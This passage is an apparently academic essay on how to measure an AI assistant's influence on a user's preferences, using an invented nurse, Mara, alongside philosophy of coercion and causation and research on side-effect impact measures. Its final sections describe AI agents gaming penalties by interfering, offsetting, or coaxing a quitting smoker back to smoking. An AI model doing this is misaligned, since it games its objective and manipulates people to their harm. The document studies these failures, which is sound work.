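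This reply does not refute all of Galbraith's case. A school can justify teaching poetry by what poetry does for people, even before any pupil wants to read a poem. The pupils' later enthusiasm would be a poor argument on its own, since a school could produce enthusiasm for many things. Similarly, if the assistant produced Mara's wish to resign, its maker cannot cite her request for help with a resignation letter as proof that the product did her good. The maker would need other evidence, such as how well the new work suits her.

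One of Galbraith's comparisons shows how this point differs from his weaker claim about urgency. A kind man begs passers-by for money for more hospital beds, but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full. The patients urgently need those beds even though the doctor caused their need, but he cannot take credit for meeting it.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and consumers also learn from one another. Even someone under pressure from a single producer would soon be influenced more by other people's example. He accused Galbraith of using vague phrases, such as wants being "dependent on" production, to imply that producers determine wants.

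The word "shape" in the sceptic's second premise is vague in the same way. If it means "contribute to", the second premise is true, but the first would then disqualify every learned taste. If it means "determine", the first premise becomes plausible, since few people would defer to wishes that someone else had entirely determined, but the second is then false of most preferences. Mara's friend, for example, contributed to her interest in companies without determining it.

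Hayek's confidence rested on facts about markets in 1961 that may not hold for assistants. Everyone sees the same soap advertisement, while Mara's assistant can answer her particular doubts every evening. Other people's example is also a weaker corrective if they use similar assistants. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, models from three companies moved people's values in much the same direction. The shifts measured so far are modest, and none amounts to an assistant determining what somebody wants. Still, whether an assistant could do so is an empirical question that can't be settled by the literature example.

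### Holding the rest fixed

The first premise fails as a claim about measurement for a simpler reason. A quarry can find the weight of a load of gravel by weighing a lorry empty, weighing it again full, and taking the difference. This works even though the empty lorry has a weight of its own, as long as the quarry uses the same lorry both times.

A baseline can measure influence in the same way. In the earlier example, the assistant raised Mara's chance of wanting a company by December from 30 per cent to 60. Her friend and the podcasts contribute to both figures, but that is no reason to distrust the 30-point difference. If the figures without the podcasts would have been 10 and 40, the assistant would still have added 30 points. If they would have been 10 and 15, it would have added only 5, and the 30 points describe its effect on someone who hears the podcasts. The 30-point figure is still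 correct in that case, but it doesn't settle how to divide the joint effect between the assistant and the podcasts.

"Everything else" has to mean everything the assistant did not cause. If the assistant recommended one of the podcasts to Mara in March, holding that podcast fixed would hide some of the assistant's effect.

Philosophers who write about coercion have needed a similar baseline to judge whether a proposal makes someone worse off. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a university ethics handout, explains why the philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as that baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt instead proposed what the handout calls a "subtraction baseline".

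It isn't always obvious how much of an influence to subtract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a case from the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than destitution, but the employer has also been preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman argued that the right comparison is with the life this person could have had without the employer's interference, possibly on the mainland.

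The same problem would arise if the company behind Mara's assistant also owned her podcast app, and the app had steered her towards interviews with founders for years. Removing only the assistant would leave the app's influence in the baseline, so a regulator asking what the company had done to its customers would get an incomplete answer.

This answer to the sceptic limits what the baseline can justify. If the friend, the podcasts and the bank belong in the baseline only because they were there anyway, their presence is no reason to favour the preferences they helped to produce, just as the weight of an empty lorry doesn't show how much a lorry ought to weigh. An assistant that served those preferences would be deferring in part to the bank's marketing department. There may be reasons to trust the bank's influence more than the assistant's, but someone has to give them, because the fact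 that the assistant played no part is not enough.

Using the baseline as a limit on how an AI changes people's preferences doesn't require the baseline to be especially good. A company has a responsibility for its own product's effects on people that it doesn't have for the effects of banks, and that gives it some reason to leave people's preferences alone. But this reason is weak, and it is outweighed if leaving them alone does serious harm.

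### The fox and the grapes

A baseline would not gain authority by being free of other people's influence either. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust in this way to fit what they can get. If satisfying wants is all that counts, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

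Nobody told the fox what to want. His preference is as free of other people's influence as a preference could be, but it still gives no good reason to leave him hungry. A taste for novels comes almost entirely from other people, and few would dismiss it for that reason. The sceptic's first premise is therefore about the wrong property, because freedom from outside influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to deserve respect.

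The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* adds that if preferences adapted to anything, they would give no guidance, since whatever we did would satisfy them. Suppose Mara would have been content on her ward in December without the assistant. If she would have been equally content after a permanent move to nights or a 10% pay cut, her contentment is a poor reason to choose any of the three situations.

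LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, adaptation happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. But a person can also consciously give something up and be content. Mara's year without the assistant could go either way. In one version, she never considers starting a company because nobody in her family has ever had savings, and she has long since stopped noticing that she might like to run something. In the other, she spends a weekend working through the finances and decides she would rather keep her pension. A record of what she wants on each date could look the same in both versions, but the assistant has a much better reason to leave her wishes alone in the second.

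Some adaptation follows a society-wide pattern. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in areas such as work, care and obedience. Suppose Mara has two brothers, and nobody has ever suggested that either of them rearrange his job to look after their mother. In January, Mara wants a day shift that leaves her evenings free for her mother. Her wish is sincere, and she would probably have kept it all year, but it also depends on an arrangement she never agreed to and her brothers have never had to defend.

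This is the structural-harm objection to the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran raise against their own proposal. They think a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation, but their reservation about addiction also covers preferences that encode discrimination or violence. In such cases, they add, a system may need to intervene to preserve a person's agency. An assistant trained to keep Mara close to her baseline would instead have a reason not to ask about her brothers.

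The objection seems right, but acting on it is risky because somebody has to decide which preferences reflect a harm. A company that sells business software has an incentive to see a nurse's reluctance to start a business as a symptom of low expectations. Public health agencies already try to change people's wish to smoke, and doctors distinguish a patient's own refusal of treatment from one produced by illness or coercion. Those judgements rest on evidence, and other people can challenge them. If an assistant's designers make similar judgements about millions of users, those judgements need at least as much scrutiny, and calling the result a correction to the baseline would make them harder to see.

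### Two meanings of "expected"

Robert Nozick met the same difficulty in his 1969 article "Coercion", which started the modern philosophical debate on the subject. He wanted to distinguish threats from offers. Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than they would otherwise be if they refuse to comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they comply. Nozick described the baseline for this comparison as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of these words can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen.

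Comparing a proposal with what usually happens and with what ought to happen usually gives the same result. People walking home do not usually get shot for keeping their wallets, and nobody ought to shoot them, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either comparison. In Nozick's best-known example, the results differ. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner promises to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, because the slave can avoid a beating that would otherwise be certain. Compared with what ought to happen, it is a threat, because nobody should beat the slave or, as Kiener adds in *Coercion*, own a slave in the first place. Most people feel sure that the slave who performs the task does so under threat, which suggests that the comparison with what usually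 happens misses something.

Natural preference evolution, the baseline used in AI research, is of the first kind. It is a forecast of what Mara would come to want without the AI, given how the people around her actually behave. A moral baseline would be what she would have come to want if they had behaved as they should. In that case, her brothers would have taken their turns looking after their mother, and the bank's advertisements might have mentioned how often new companies fail.

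The forecast and the moral baseline can lead to opposite judgments of the same conversation. Suppose the assistant asks Mara one evening why her brothers never help, and within a month she no longer wants a job that fits around her mother's needs. The assistant has moved her preferences away from the forecast but closer to the moral baseline, which is what they should have had the chance to become. If it had quietly found her the day shift instead, a comparison with the forecast would show no influence, and her preferences would be as far from the moral baseline as before.

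Another weakness of forecasts is that anything done for long enough becomes normal. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout from the same ethics course, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which someone will save a drowning man only on a condition. The proposal is a threat where people routinely rescue drowning swimmers, but an offer where they routinely let them drown. Similarly, flattery becomes normal when a company compares each version of an assistant only with the one before. The inaction policy avoids this by removing the assistant altogether, but it leaves in place whatever other companies have made routine.

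When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the world without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. Critics have objected that preferences are a poor guide to baselines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a more thoroughly preference-based version of the idea, notes that customers would like free electricity, but a company that cuts them off for not paying isn't thereby coercing them.

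The solution has a deeper problem when applied to preference change. The slave wants the beatings to stop both before and after the proposal, but Mara's preferences are themselves in dispute. In January she might choose a future in which she stays a nurse, and in December one in which the assistant talked her out of it. Asking her to pick the baseline requires deciding whether to rely on her January or December preferences, and the baseline was supposed to help with that decision.

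A moral baseline avoids this by appealing to something other than her preferences, but it has problems of its own. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a threat proposes to make people worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. It is clear enough that a beating violates someone's rights, but there is no comparable account of what a nurse ought to want by December. The most defensible moral baseline would therefore cover how others should treat Mara and leave what she wants up to her. This brings it closer to standards that judge how a system influences people without asking what they would otherwise have wanted.

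Kiener also reports the objection that moral definitions of coercion are circular, and it applies here. If "the assistant influenced her" means that it moved her away from where she would have been with proper treatment, the statement already includes a moral judgement and cannot be independent evidence for one. This is a good reason to keep measuring influence against the plain forecast, even when that forecast describes a bad life, and to judge the influence separately.

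### Preferences made in the asking

Both kinds of baseline assume that, without an assistant, Mara would have had definite preferences on each date. A large body of psychological research casts doubt on this. Kanwal and Tran draw on Paul Slovic's 1995 article *The construction of preference* and a 2006 book of the same title, edited by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic. According to this work, people asked what they prefer often construct an answer on the spot from the wording of the question, the alternatives on offer and other cues, rather than retrieving a stored ranking.

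People's stated preferences can change even when the options stay the same. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments on framing, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die. Stated preferences also vary with the order of the questions and with whether researchers ask people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise treat preferences as something people construct from their reasons and values, so on their view a list of someone's preferences is not the most basic fact about what matters to that person.

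In August of the year without the assistant, Mara might pick her ward if someone asked her to choose between it and a company of her own. But if someone asked how much pay she would give up for each, she might name the larger sum for the company. Neither answer has to be a mistake, and there may be no further fact about which she preferred before anyone asked.

Researchers can still measure an assistant's effect by putting the same question, in the same words, to people with and without the assistant and comparing their answers. The comparison measures a shift in responses to that question, and a different question might produce a larger shift or none. If choosing, rating and pricing all show a shift in the same direction, it is reasonable to say that what people want has changed. If they disagree, a single figure for the induced preference shift would hide that disagreement, which is the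 most interesting result.

The assistant also asks questions, and every few weeks it might ask Mara to describe her ideal working life. In the year without it, perhaps nobody does. Part of its effect may then be that she has any view about running a company. Calling this a preference change is slightly misleading, because she had no earlier preference for the new one to replace. This case is also a problem for the distance measures in the last two sections, which compare two preferences and don't define a distance between having a preference and having none.

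Some preferences are still more stable than others. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice mostly changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain, and broad values such as security tend to last. Mara's wish to keep her mother safe would probably stay the same regardless of wording. Hayek similarly wrote that people look to their neighbours and to shop displays when they have not yet formed firm habits. The idea of an underlying path therefore works best for things Mara has cared about for years and worst for options she has just discovered, which are often the ones people take to an assistant.

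This is a serious obstacle for a designer who wants the assistant to serve what Mara would have wanted without it. In that other year, nobody asked Mara what she wanted, so the designer has to decide how to word the question before her wishes can guide the assistant. The wording could determine whether she chooses the ward or the company.

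## Separating the AI's share from that of friends, media and advertising

Suppose a researcher asks Mara, in the same words in every version of her year, how strongly she wants to start a company, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the year she actually lived, with both the assistant and the friend, she answers 80 in December. No one can observe her answers in the other three versions, so the ones given here are invented.

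| | Without the friend | With the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 40 | 50 |
| With the assistant | 50 | 80 |

Mara's wish stands at 80 points. It would be at 50 without the assistant, 50 without the friend, and 40 without either. Together they therefore added 40 points, not the 60 we would get by adding the 30-point drops from removing each one alone.

The sum is too high because it counts 20 points twice. The assistant and the friend each add 10 points alone. Another 20 appear only when Mara has both, perhaps because the friend made starting a company seem possible and the assistant helped her plan it. Removing either one loses all 20, so the sum includes them once for the assistant and again for the friend.

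Both 30-point figures are correct. If Mara had never installed the app and nothing else had changed, she would stand 30 points lower. But that figure is not the assistant's share of the 40 points.

### Dividing forty points

Some joint effects can be divided between their causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) describes a particle accelerating under both gravity and electricity. One law gives the gravitational force and another the electrical force, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. Nobody has laws like these for the influence of friends and assistants, and the 20 joint points don't belong to either.

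Game theorists have a standard rule for such cases, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the possible orders. If the assistant arrives before the friend, it takes Mara from 40 to 50. If it arrives after her, it takes Mara from 50 to 80. Its share is therefore

½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 20.

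The friend's share is also 20, and the two shares add up to 40.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole. Contributors who make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and one who never makes any difference must get nothing. When there are two results to divide, dividing each separately and adding up the shares must give the same answer as dividing their sum. These conditions are sensible for sharing out a profit, but none of them is based on what happened in Mara's mind. The rule splits the joint 20 points equally because it gives every possible order of arrival equal weight. If the friend started her company in March and the assistant took up the subject in June, assigning credit by date would give the friend 10 points and the assistant 30.

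The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the friend runs her company with a business partner, and neither of them would have impressed Mara without the other. If we count them as two contributors, the assistant's share drops from 20 to about 17, even though its conversations with Mara and their effect on her haven't changed. A maker could therefore reduce its share of the blame by listing more people as contributors.

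For these reasons, the Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility, for example among companies that must jointly pay compensation, than for finding out what an assistant did. Biologists have a similar problem with genes and environment. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), it is widely accepted that crediting either one makes no sense in a single case, though one may account for more of the variation across a population. A researcher could likewise ask whether assistants or friends explain more of the differences among a thousand nurses. But if every nurse used the same assistant in the same way, it would explain none of those differences, however much it had changed their preferences.

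### A rival in reserve

Removing the assistant from the baseline can also reduce its measured influence to zero, as in the earlier case where Mara would have turned to an equally persuasive rival. Suppose the rival came with her phone, but she never opened it because she already had this assistant. Her wish would then be at 80 with or without this assistant.

Philosophers call this preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without it. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this in 1973 by tracing a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on the woman who fired it. By then the other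 assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet. Mara's case has a similar chain if she deleted the rival app in March and the assistant persuaded her in June.

The chain breaks if the backup is still active. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. No step between Suzy's throw and the broken glass passes Lewis's test, because at every point Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Mara would be in the same position if a second assistant on her work computer had been making the same case a few weeks behind the first.

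An assistant that only brought Mara's wish forward by three weeks caused the wish's timing, which is much less than causing the wish. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares whole paths, so it would count the early arrival as influence. This is rather like saying that if Billy had broken the bottle slightly later, that would have been a different event. Lewis didn't adopt that view because it counts too many things as causes. If a man eats dinner and then drinks poison, the full stomach slows his death, but few people would say that dinner killed him.

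Many philosophers now use a different test, which holds fixed what the backup actually did. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. For Mara, we take away the assistant and keep the fact that no rival ever persuaded her. Her wish drops to 50, so the assistant's effect is again 30 points.

This test works only if the model includes the rival. If the model contains only two facts, whether Mara has the assistant and whether she wants a company, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the assistant again makes no difference. The test also involves imagining an odd world in which Mara has no assistant and never opens the rival on her phone. Imagining that world helps show which product persuaded her, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict what she would do without the assistant.

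### Two definitions of harm

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for AI systems to reason about it. Both had to deal with backup causes, and both added a default to compare with what happened.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

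- the person ends up below the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One way to test whether an event caused an outcome is to check whether the outcome would have happened without the event, holding fixed that no backup cause produced it. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. Holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

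The default also distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but nobody would ordinarily say that Batman harmed him, so the default is having no clubs. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, the default is plausibly that he gets them, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default and accept that reasonable people will disagree.

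Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. The harm of an action is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over what might have happened, with cases where they would have been worse off counted as zero:

harm = E[max(0, *U*_default − *U*_actual)]

Here *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered, 10 per cent of the total. Similarly, two assistants could leave equal numbers of nurses wanting a company even if one had changed the minds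 of many more nurses, some towards wanting a company and some away from it.

Richens and colleagues handle backup causes by choosing which causal routes to count. In one example, Alice robs a man of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. To find the harm Alice did, they compare her robbery with a default of not robbing him, and block the route by which her restraint would have led Eve to rob him. Without the block, he would lose his clubs either way and they would find no harm.

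Each group has a fair criticism of the other. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who is free to choose the routes can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that an automatic rule classifies harmless choices as harmful. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. The automatic rule holds fixed that the second sniper never fired. On that assumption a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as harming him, even though he would have died whatever the officer did.

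Richens and colleagues also describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from a man just before a better thief would have stolen two. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues block the causal path through the other wrongdoer in the robbery but leave it open in the shooting, because the shooter acted to prevent something worse. Treating the cases differently seems right, but the reason for doing so comes from outside the model, as it did with the conspiracy videos and the personal trainer.

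The defaults therefore mostly shift the problem to the choice of default. They still help, because two people who disagree about whether an assistant harmed Mara can find out whether they disagree about the facts or about the default. In some settings the choice is easy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision aid with the same expert working alone, and counts harm only where the expert would have been right without help. The choice is harder in Mara's case because there is no right answer to check her wish against.

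The default matters even more when there are more options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three hypothetical ways of managing tuberculosis by how many patients would do better or worse. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. Similarly, a regulator who approved each new assistant by comparing it with the last could end up back at the first. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes, which always gives a consistent ranking, but averages can't distinguish the drug that harms nobody from the one that kills some patients who would have recovered untreated.

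Both definitions need a score for how good each outcome is for Mara, but neither specifies whether to base it on her January or her December preferences, and choosing a default doesn't settle this either.

### When the assistant changes the friend

So far the friend's behaviour has not depended on the assistant. Now suppose that she uses it too, and that without its encouragement she would not have started the company she told Mara about. Removing the assistant then also removes the friend's example, and Mara's wish falls from 80 all the way to 40.

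That 40-point drop is the total effect. To break it down, we need the definitions that Pearl gives in general form in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013).

- The natural direct effect is what the assistant does to Mara if the friend stays as she would have been without it: 50 − 40 = 10.
- The natural indirect effect is what happens if Mara has no assistant but the friend behaves as the assistant led her to: also 50 − 40 = 10.
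- The controlled direct effect is what the assistant does to Mara when we fix the friend's behaviour ourselves. It is 10 if the friend has no company and 30 if she has one.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 20 points, half the total. The other 20 are the same joint effect as before. Pearl's formula makes the parts add up to the total by measuring one of them as a loss from the full situation. Taking the assistant away from Mara while the friend keeps her company removes 30 points, and adding the indirect 10 makes 40. We could equally assign the joint points to the friend.

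Pearl shows that which effect to measure depends on the decision. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A doctor who wants to know how much the drug helps patients under current conditions needs the total effect. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would then take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. In a discrimination case, a court wants to know whether an applicant's sex affected the hiring decision directly, apart from any effect on their qualifications.

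"The AI's influence" on Mara should normally include what reached her through the friend. The assistant changed the friend, so the friend's new behaviour is not part of the background. The maker could fairly say that the friend is an adult who chose to talk about her company, but that is an argument about blame, and it doesn't reduce the effect on Mara. A limit that covered only direct effects would also leave a system free to steer people through their friends. Whether the inaction baseline captures this route depends on how widely the inaction applies. If the assistant is silent only in Mara's app, the friend still has her company and the comparison gives 30. If it is silent for everyone, the comparison gives 40. (In an experiment, the same route causes spillover into the control group.)

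The same scheme applies to the rival. The assistant directly raised Mara's wish by 30 points, but its presence on her phone also kept out the rival, which would have raised her wish by the same amount, so its total effect is zero. Anyone asking which product persuaded her should count the route through the friend and block the one through the rival. Otherwise, when two products would have had the same effect, neither is counted as having persuaded her. In deciding whether to delete the app, Mara should leave both routes open, because she may start using the rival if she deletes it.

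Researchers can do this kind of breakdown when they know the rules of the world they are studying. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient for sepsis. The treatment failed, but they estimated that it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. About 46 per cent of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would then have acted, and 54 per cent from the change in the patient's condition. They used the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. There is no such simulator for Mara and her friend, and even with one the researchers needed an extra assumption, because models that fit the same data can give different answers about what would have happened in a given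 case.

### Many systems, one direction

The friend and the assistant reinforced each other, so the sum of their separate effects was too high. When systems do similar work, the sum can be too low. In an example without the friend, five systems promote the idea of a company: the assistant, a search engine, a podcast app, a job site and a social feed. Together they take Mara from 40 to 80.

In the simplest case, each of the five systems adds 8 points to Mara's wish to resign, which doubles from 40 to 80. Five separate studies would each find a small effect, and a rule that flagged shifts of more than 10 points would pass every product. If Mara resigns once her wish reaches 70, she would still resign with any one system removed, because her wish would be at 72.

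The separate effects may be smaller still if the systems overlap. Suppose any one of them alone would take Mara to 70, and any two or more would take her to 80. With all five in place, removing any one changes nothing, so five accurate studies would each report an effect of zero. The Shapley value does better here because it gives each system 8 points, and the shares add up to 40.

Philosophers call the extreme version overdetermination, where Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together and either would have broken it. If we hold Billy's throw fixed, Suzy's makes no difference, because his rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The encyclopedia describes a looser test, in which we suppose that Billy never threw and then check whether Suzy's throw matters. By that test each of the five systems is a cause of Mara's wish, since each would have raised it by 30 points on its own. But those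 effects add up to 150 points, far more than the 40 that the systems produced together.

Removing all five systems at once is the only way to measure their joint effect directly, and someone has to decide which systems belong in the group. A regulator concerned with assistants would remove only the assistant and treat the other four systems as background. In the overlapping case, that regulator would find no effect.

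## Baselines in measures of an AI's side effects

An engineer who trains a system to leave the world mostly alone has to pick one baseline, because training requires a number at every step, while a regulator can compare an AI with several baselines and report all the results. Researchers first worked through this choice with robots and physical objects. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, since its instructions covered only the box. Its designers could forbid it to break vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore looked for an impact measure, a general measure of how much a system changes the world.

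### A price on change

The designer subtracts the measure from whatever the system earns for doing its job:

R = task reward − λ × distance

Distance is how far the world now is from the baseline, and λ (lambda) is the penalty subtracted from the system's reward for each unit of distance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to cover most of the proposals in the field. With a suitable λ, a robot will walk round a vase, because the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase would. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

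Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early baseline for a very powerful AI with a goal such as making paperclips. They wanted the AI to make a few more paperclips and change little else. Their baseline was the world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggested sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that would have a tiny chance of blocking it. They also noted that people whose AI fails to start will probably try again.

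λ is hard to choose. If it is too low, the penalty doesn't restrain the system, and if it is too high, the system does nothing useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump from a system that won't act to one that acts unsafely.

### Three distances for one smoker

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In an invented example, Mara's colleague Joe is giving up smoking with the help of an AI. His craving for cigarettes starts at 8 on a ten-point scale and would fall by 1 point a week without help. With the AI it falls faster.

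| | Start | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving with the AI | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Craving if the AI had never acted | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Craving if the AI had done nothing that week | – | 7 | 4 |

The three baselines give different distances for how far the AI has moved Joe by week two. Measured from the starting state, the distance is 8 − 3 = 5, which includes the 2 points his craving would have fallen anyway. Measured from inaction, it is 6 − 3 = 3, which is how much lower his craving is because of the AI. Measured from stepwise inaction, it is 4 − 3 = 1, which is the AI's contribution in the second week alone, after it had helped bring him down to 5 in the first.

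### Keeping everything as it was

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested the starting state as a baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it, while the AI has to reach a square elsewhere on the grid. It can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state. With two of the three distance measures that the researchers tried, the AI took the dish off the belt. (The third gave the maximum penalty whatever the AI did, so interfering gained it nothing.)

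This is interference, because the system blocks changes that would have happened without it. The same would happen with Joe. If the AI does nothing for eight weeks, his craving falls from 8 to zero, and the weekly distances from the starting state add up to 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 points. If the AI encourages him to smoke just enough to keep his craving at 8, the distances add up to zero. An AI that used people's initial preferences as its baseline would have the same reason to stop a teenager from losing interest in a computer game, or Mara from tiring of night shifts.

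Interference can also come from an aim that sounds generous. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable. Some of those tasks might involve the sushi, so the AI took it from the customer in every run. It stopped once the reward covered only tasks that would still have been achievable if the AI had done nothing. An assistant rewarded for keeping Mara's options open might similarly discourage her from marrying, having a child or resigning, since each closes some options.

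The 2020 paper also gives an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the reward or penalty for side effects. If the system can then score higher than it would by following the baseline policy, it has an incentive to interfere. Joe's AI fails this test when its baseline is the starting state, because it can score 36 points higher by keeping him smoking.

### Helping, then undoing the help

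Comparing the world with one in which the system never acted removes this incentive. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the system incurs no penalty for the meal. But the inaction baseline also has a fault, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 by putting a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the AI earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several of the distance measures, the AI took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back.

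This is offsetting, and it could take an unpleasant form in Joe's case. Suppose his AI earns 50 points when his craving reaches 3, and that λ is 1. If it then leaves him alone, his craving falls to zero by week five. The penalty continues until week eight, when his craving would have reached zero without the AI, and by then it totals 17 points. Alternatively, the AI can coax him back to smoking in week three and raise his craving to 5, where it would have been without help. The penalty then stops at 5 points, so the AI keeps its 50 points and scores 12 more than if it had left him alone.

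Reversing a change can do more harm the longer the system waits. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that other people may have made decisions based on the change by the time a system reverses it. Joe may have promised his daughter a holiday paid for with the money he used to spend on cigarettes. Mara may have signed a lease on an office.

The inaction baseline also penalises the AI for people's own responses to what it did. Suppose Joe, breathing more easily, joins a running club that the AI never mentioned. He wouldn't have joined it without the AI, so his new enthusiasm adds to the distance from the baseline, and the AI has a reason to discourage it.

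### Starting the comparison again at every step

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the system compares acting with doing nothing from that point on. Joe's AI receives a penalty of 2 points in the first week and 1 in the second, and none after that if it leaves him alone. Raising his craving back to 5 in week three would add a penalty of 3 points, because the craving would otherwise have fallen to 2.

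Turner and colleagues say that choosing each baseline involves a different assumption about where the good arrangement of the world comes from. Using the starting state means assuming that the world is already well arranged, and using inaction means assuming that existing processes would arrange it well. Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that those processes keep rearranging the world in response to the system. When the stepwise baseline is applied to people, whatever Joe does after each message, including joining the running club, counts as his own response. This is attractive because people do respond to advice in ways that are their own. But it also means that once the AI has put an idea into someone's head, the idea becomes part of the next baseline.

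The comparison can therefore miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing more. A comparable case with a person might be a chatbot that persuades a teenager to try one cigarette. The usual remedy is to simulate the futures with and without the action for a while, assuming that the system does nothing more in either. Lindner and colleagues object that this remedy judges an action without allowing for the follow-up actions that would make it safe. An assistant that asked Mara why her brothers never help with their mother might look harmful if the simulation assumed that it would never speak to her again.

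Even with such simulations, the stepwise baseline can remove the incentive to clean up. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An AI must open the front door to go shopping, but if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors and break it. The AI is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the AI gains nothing by closing the door.

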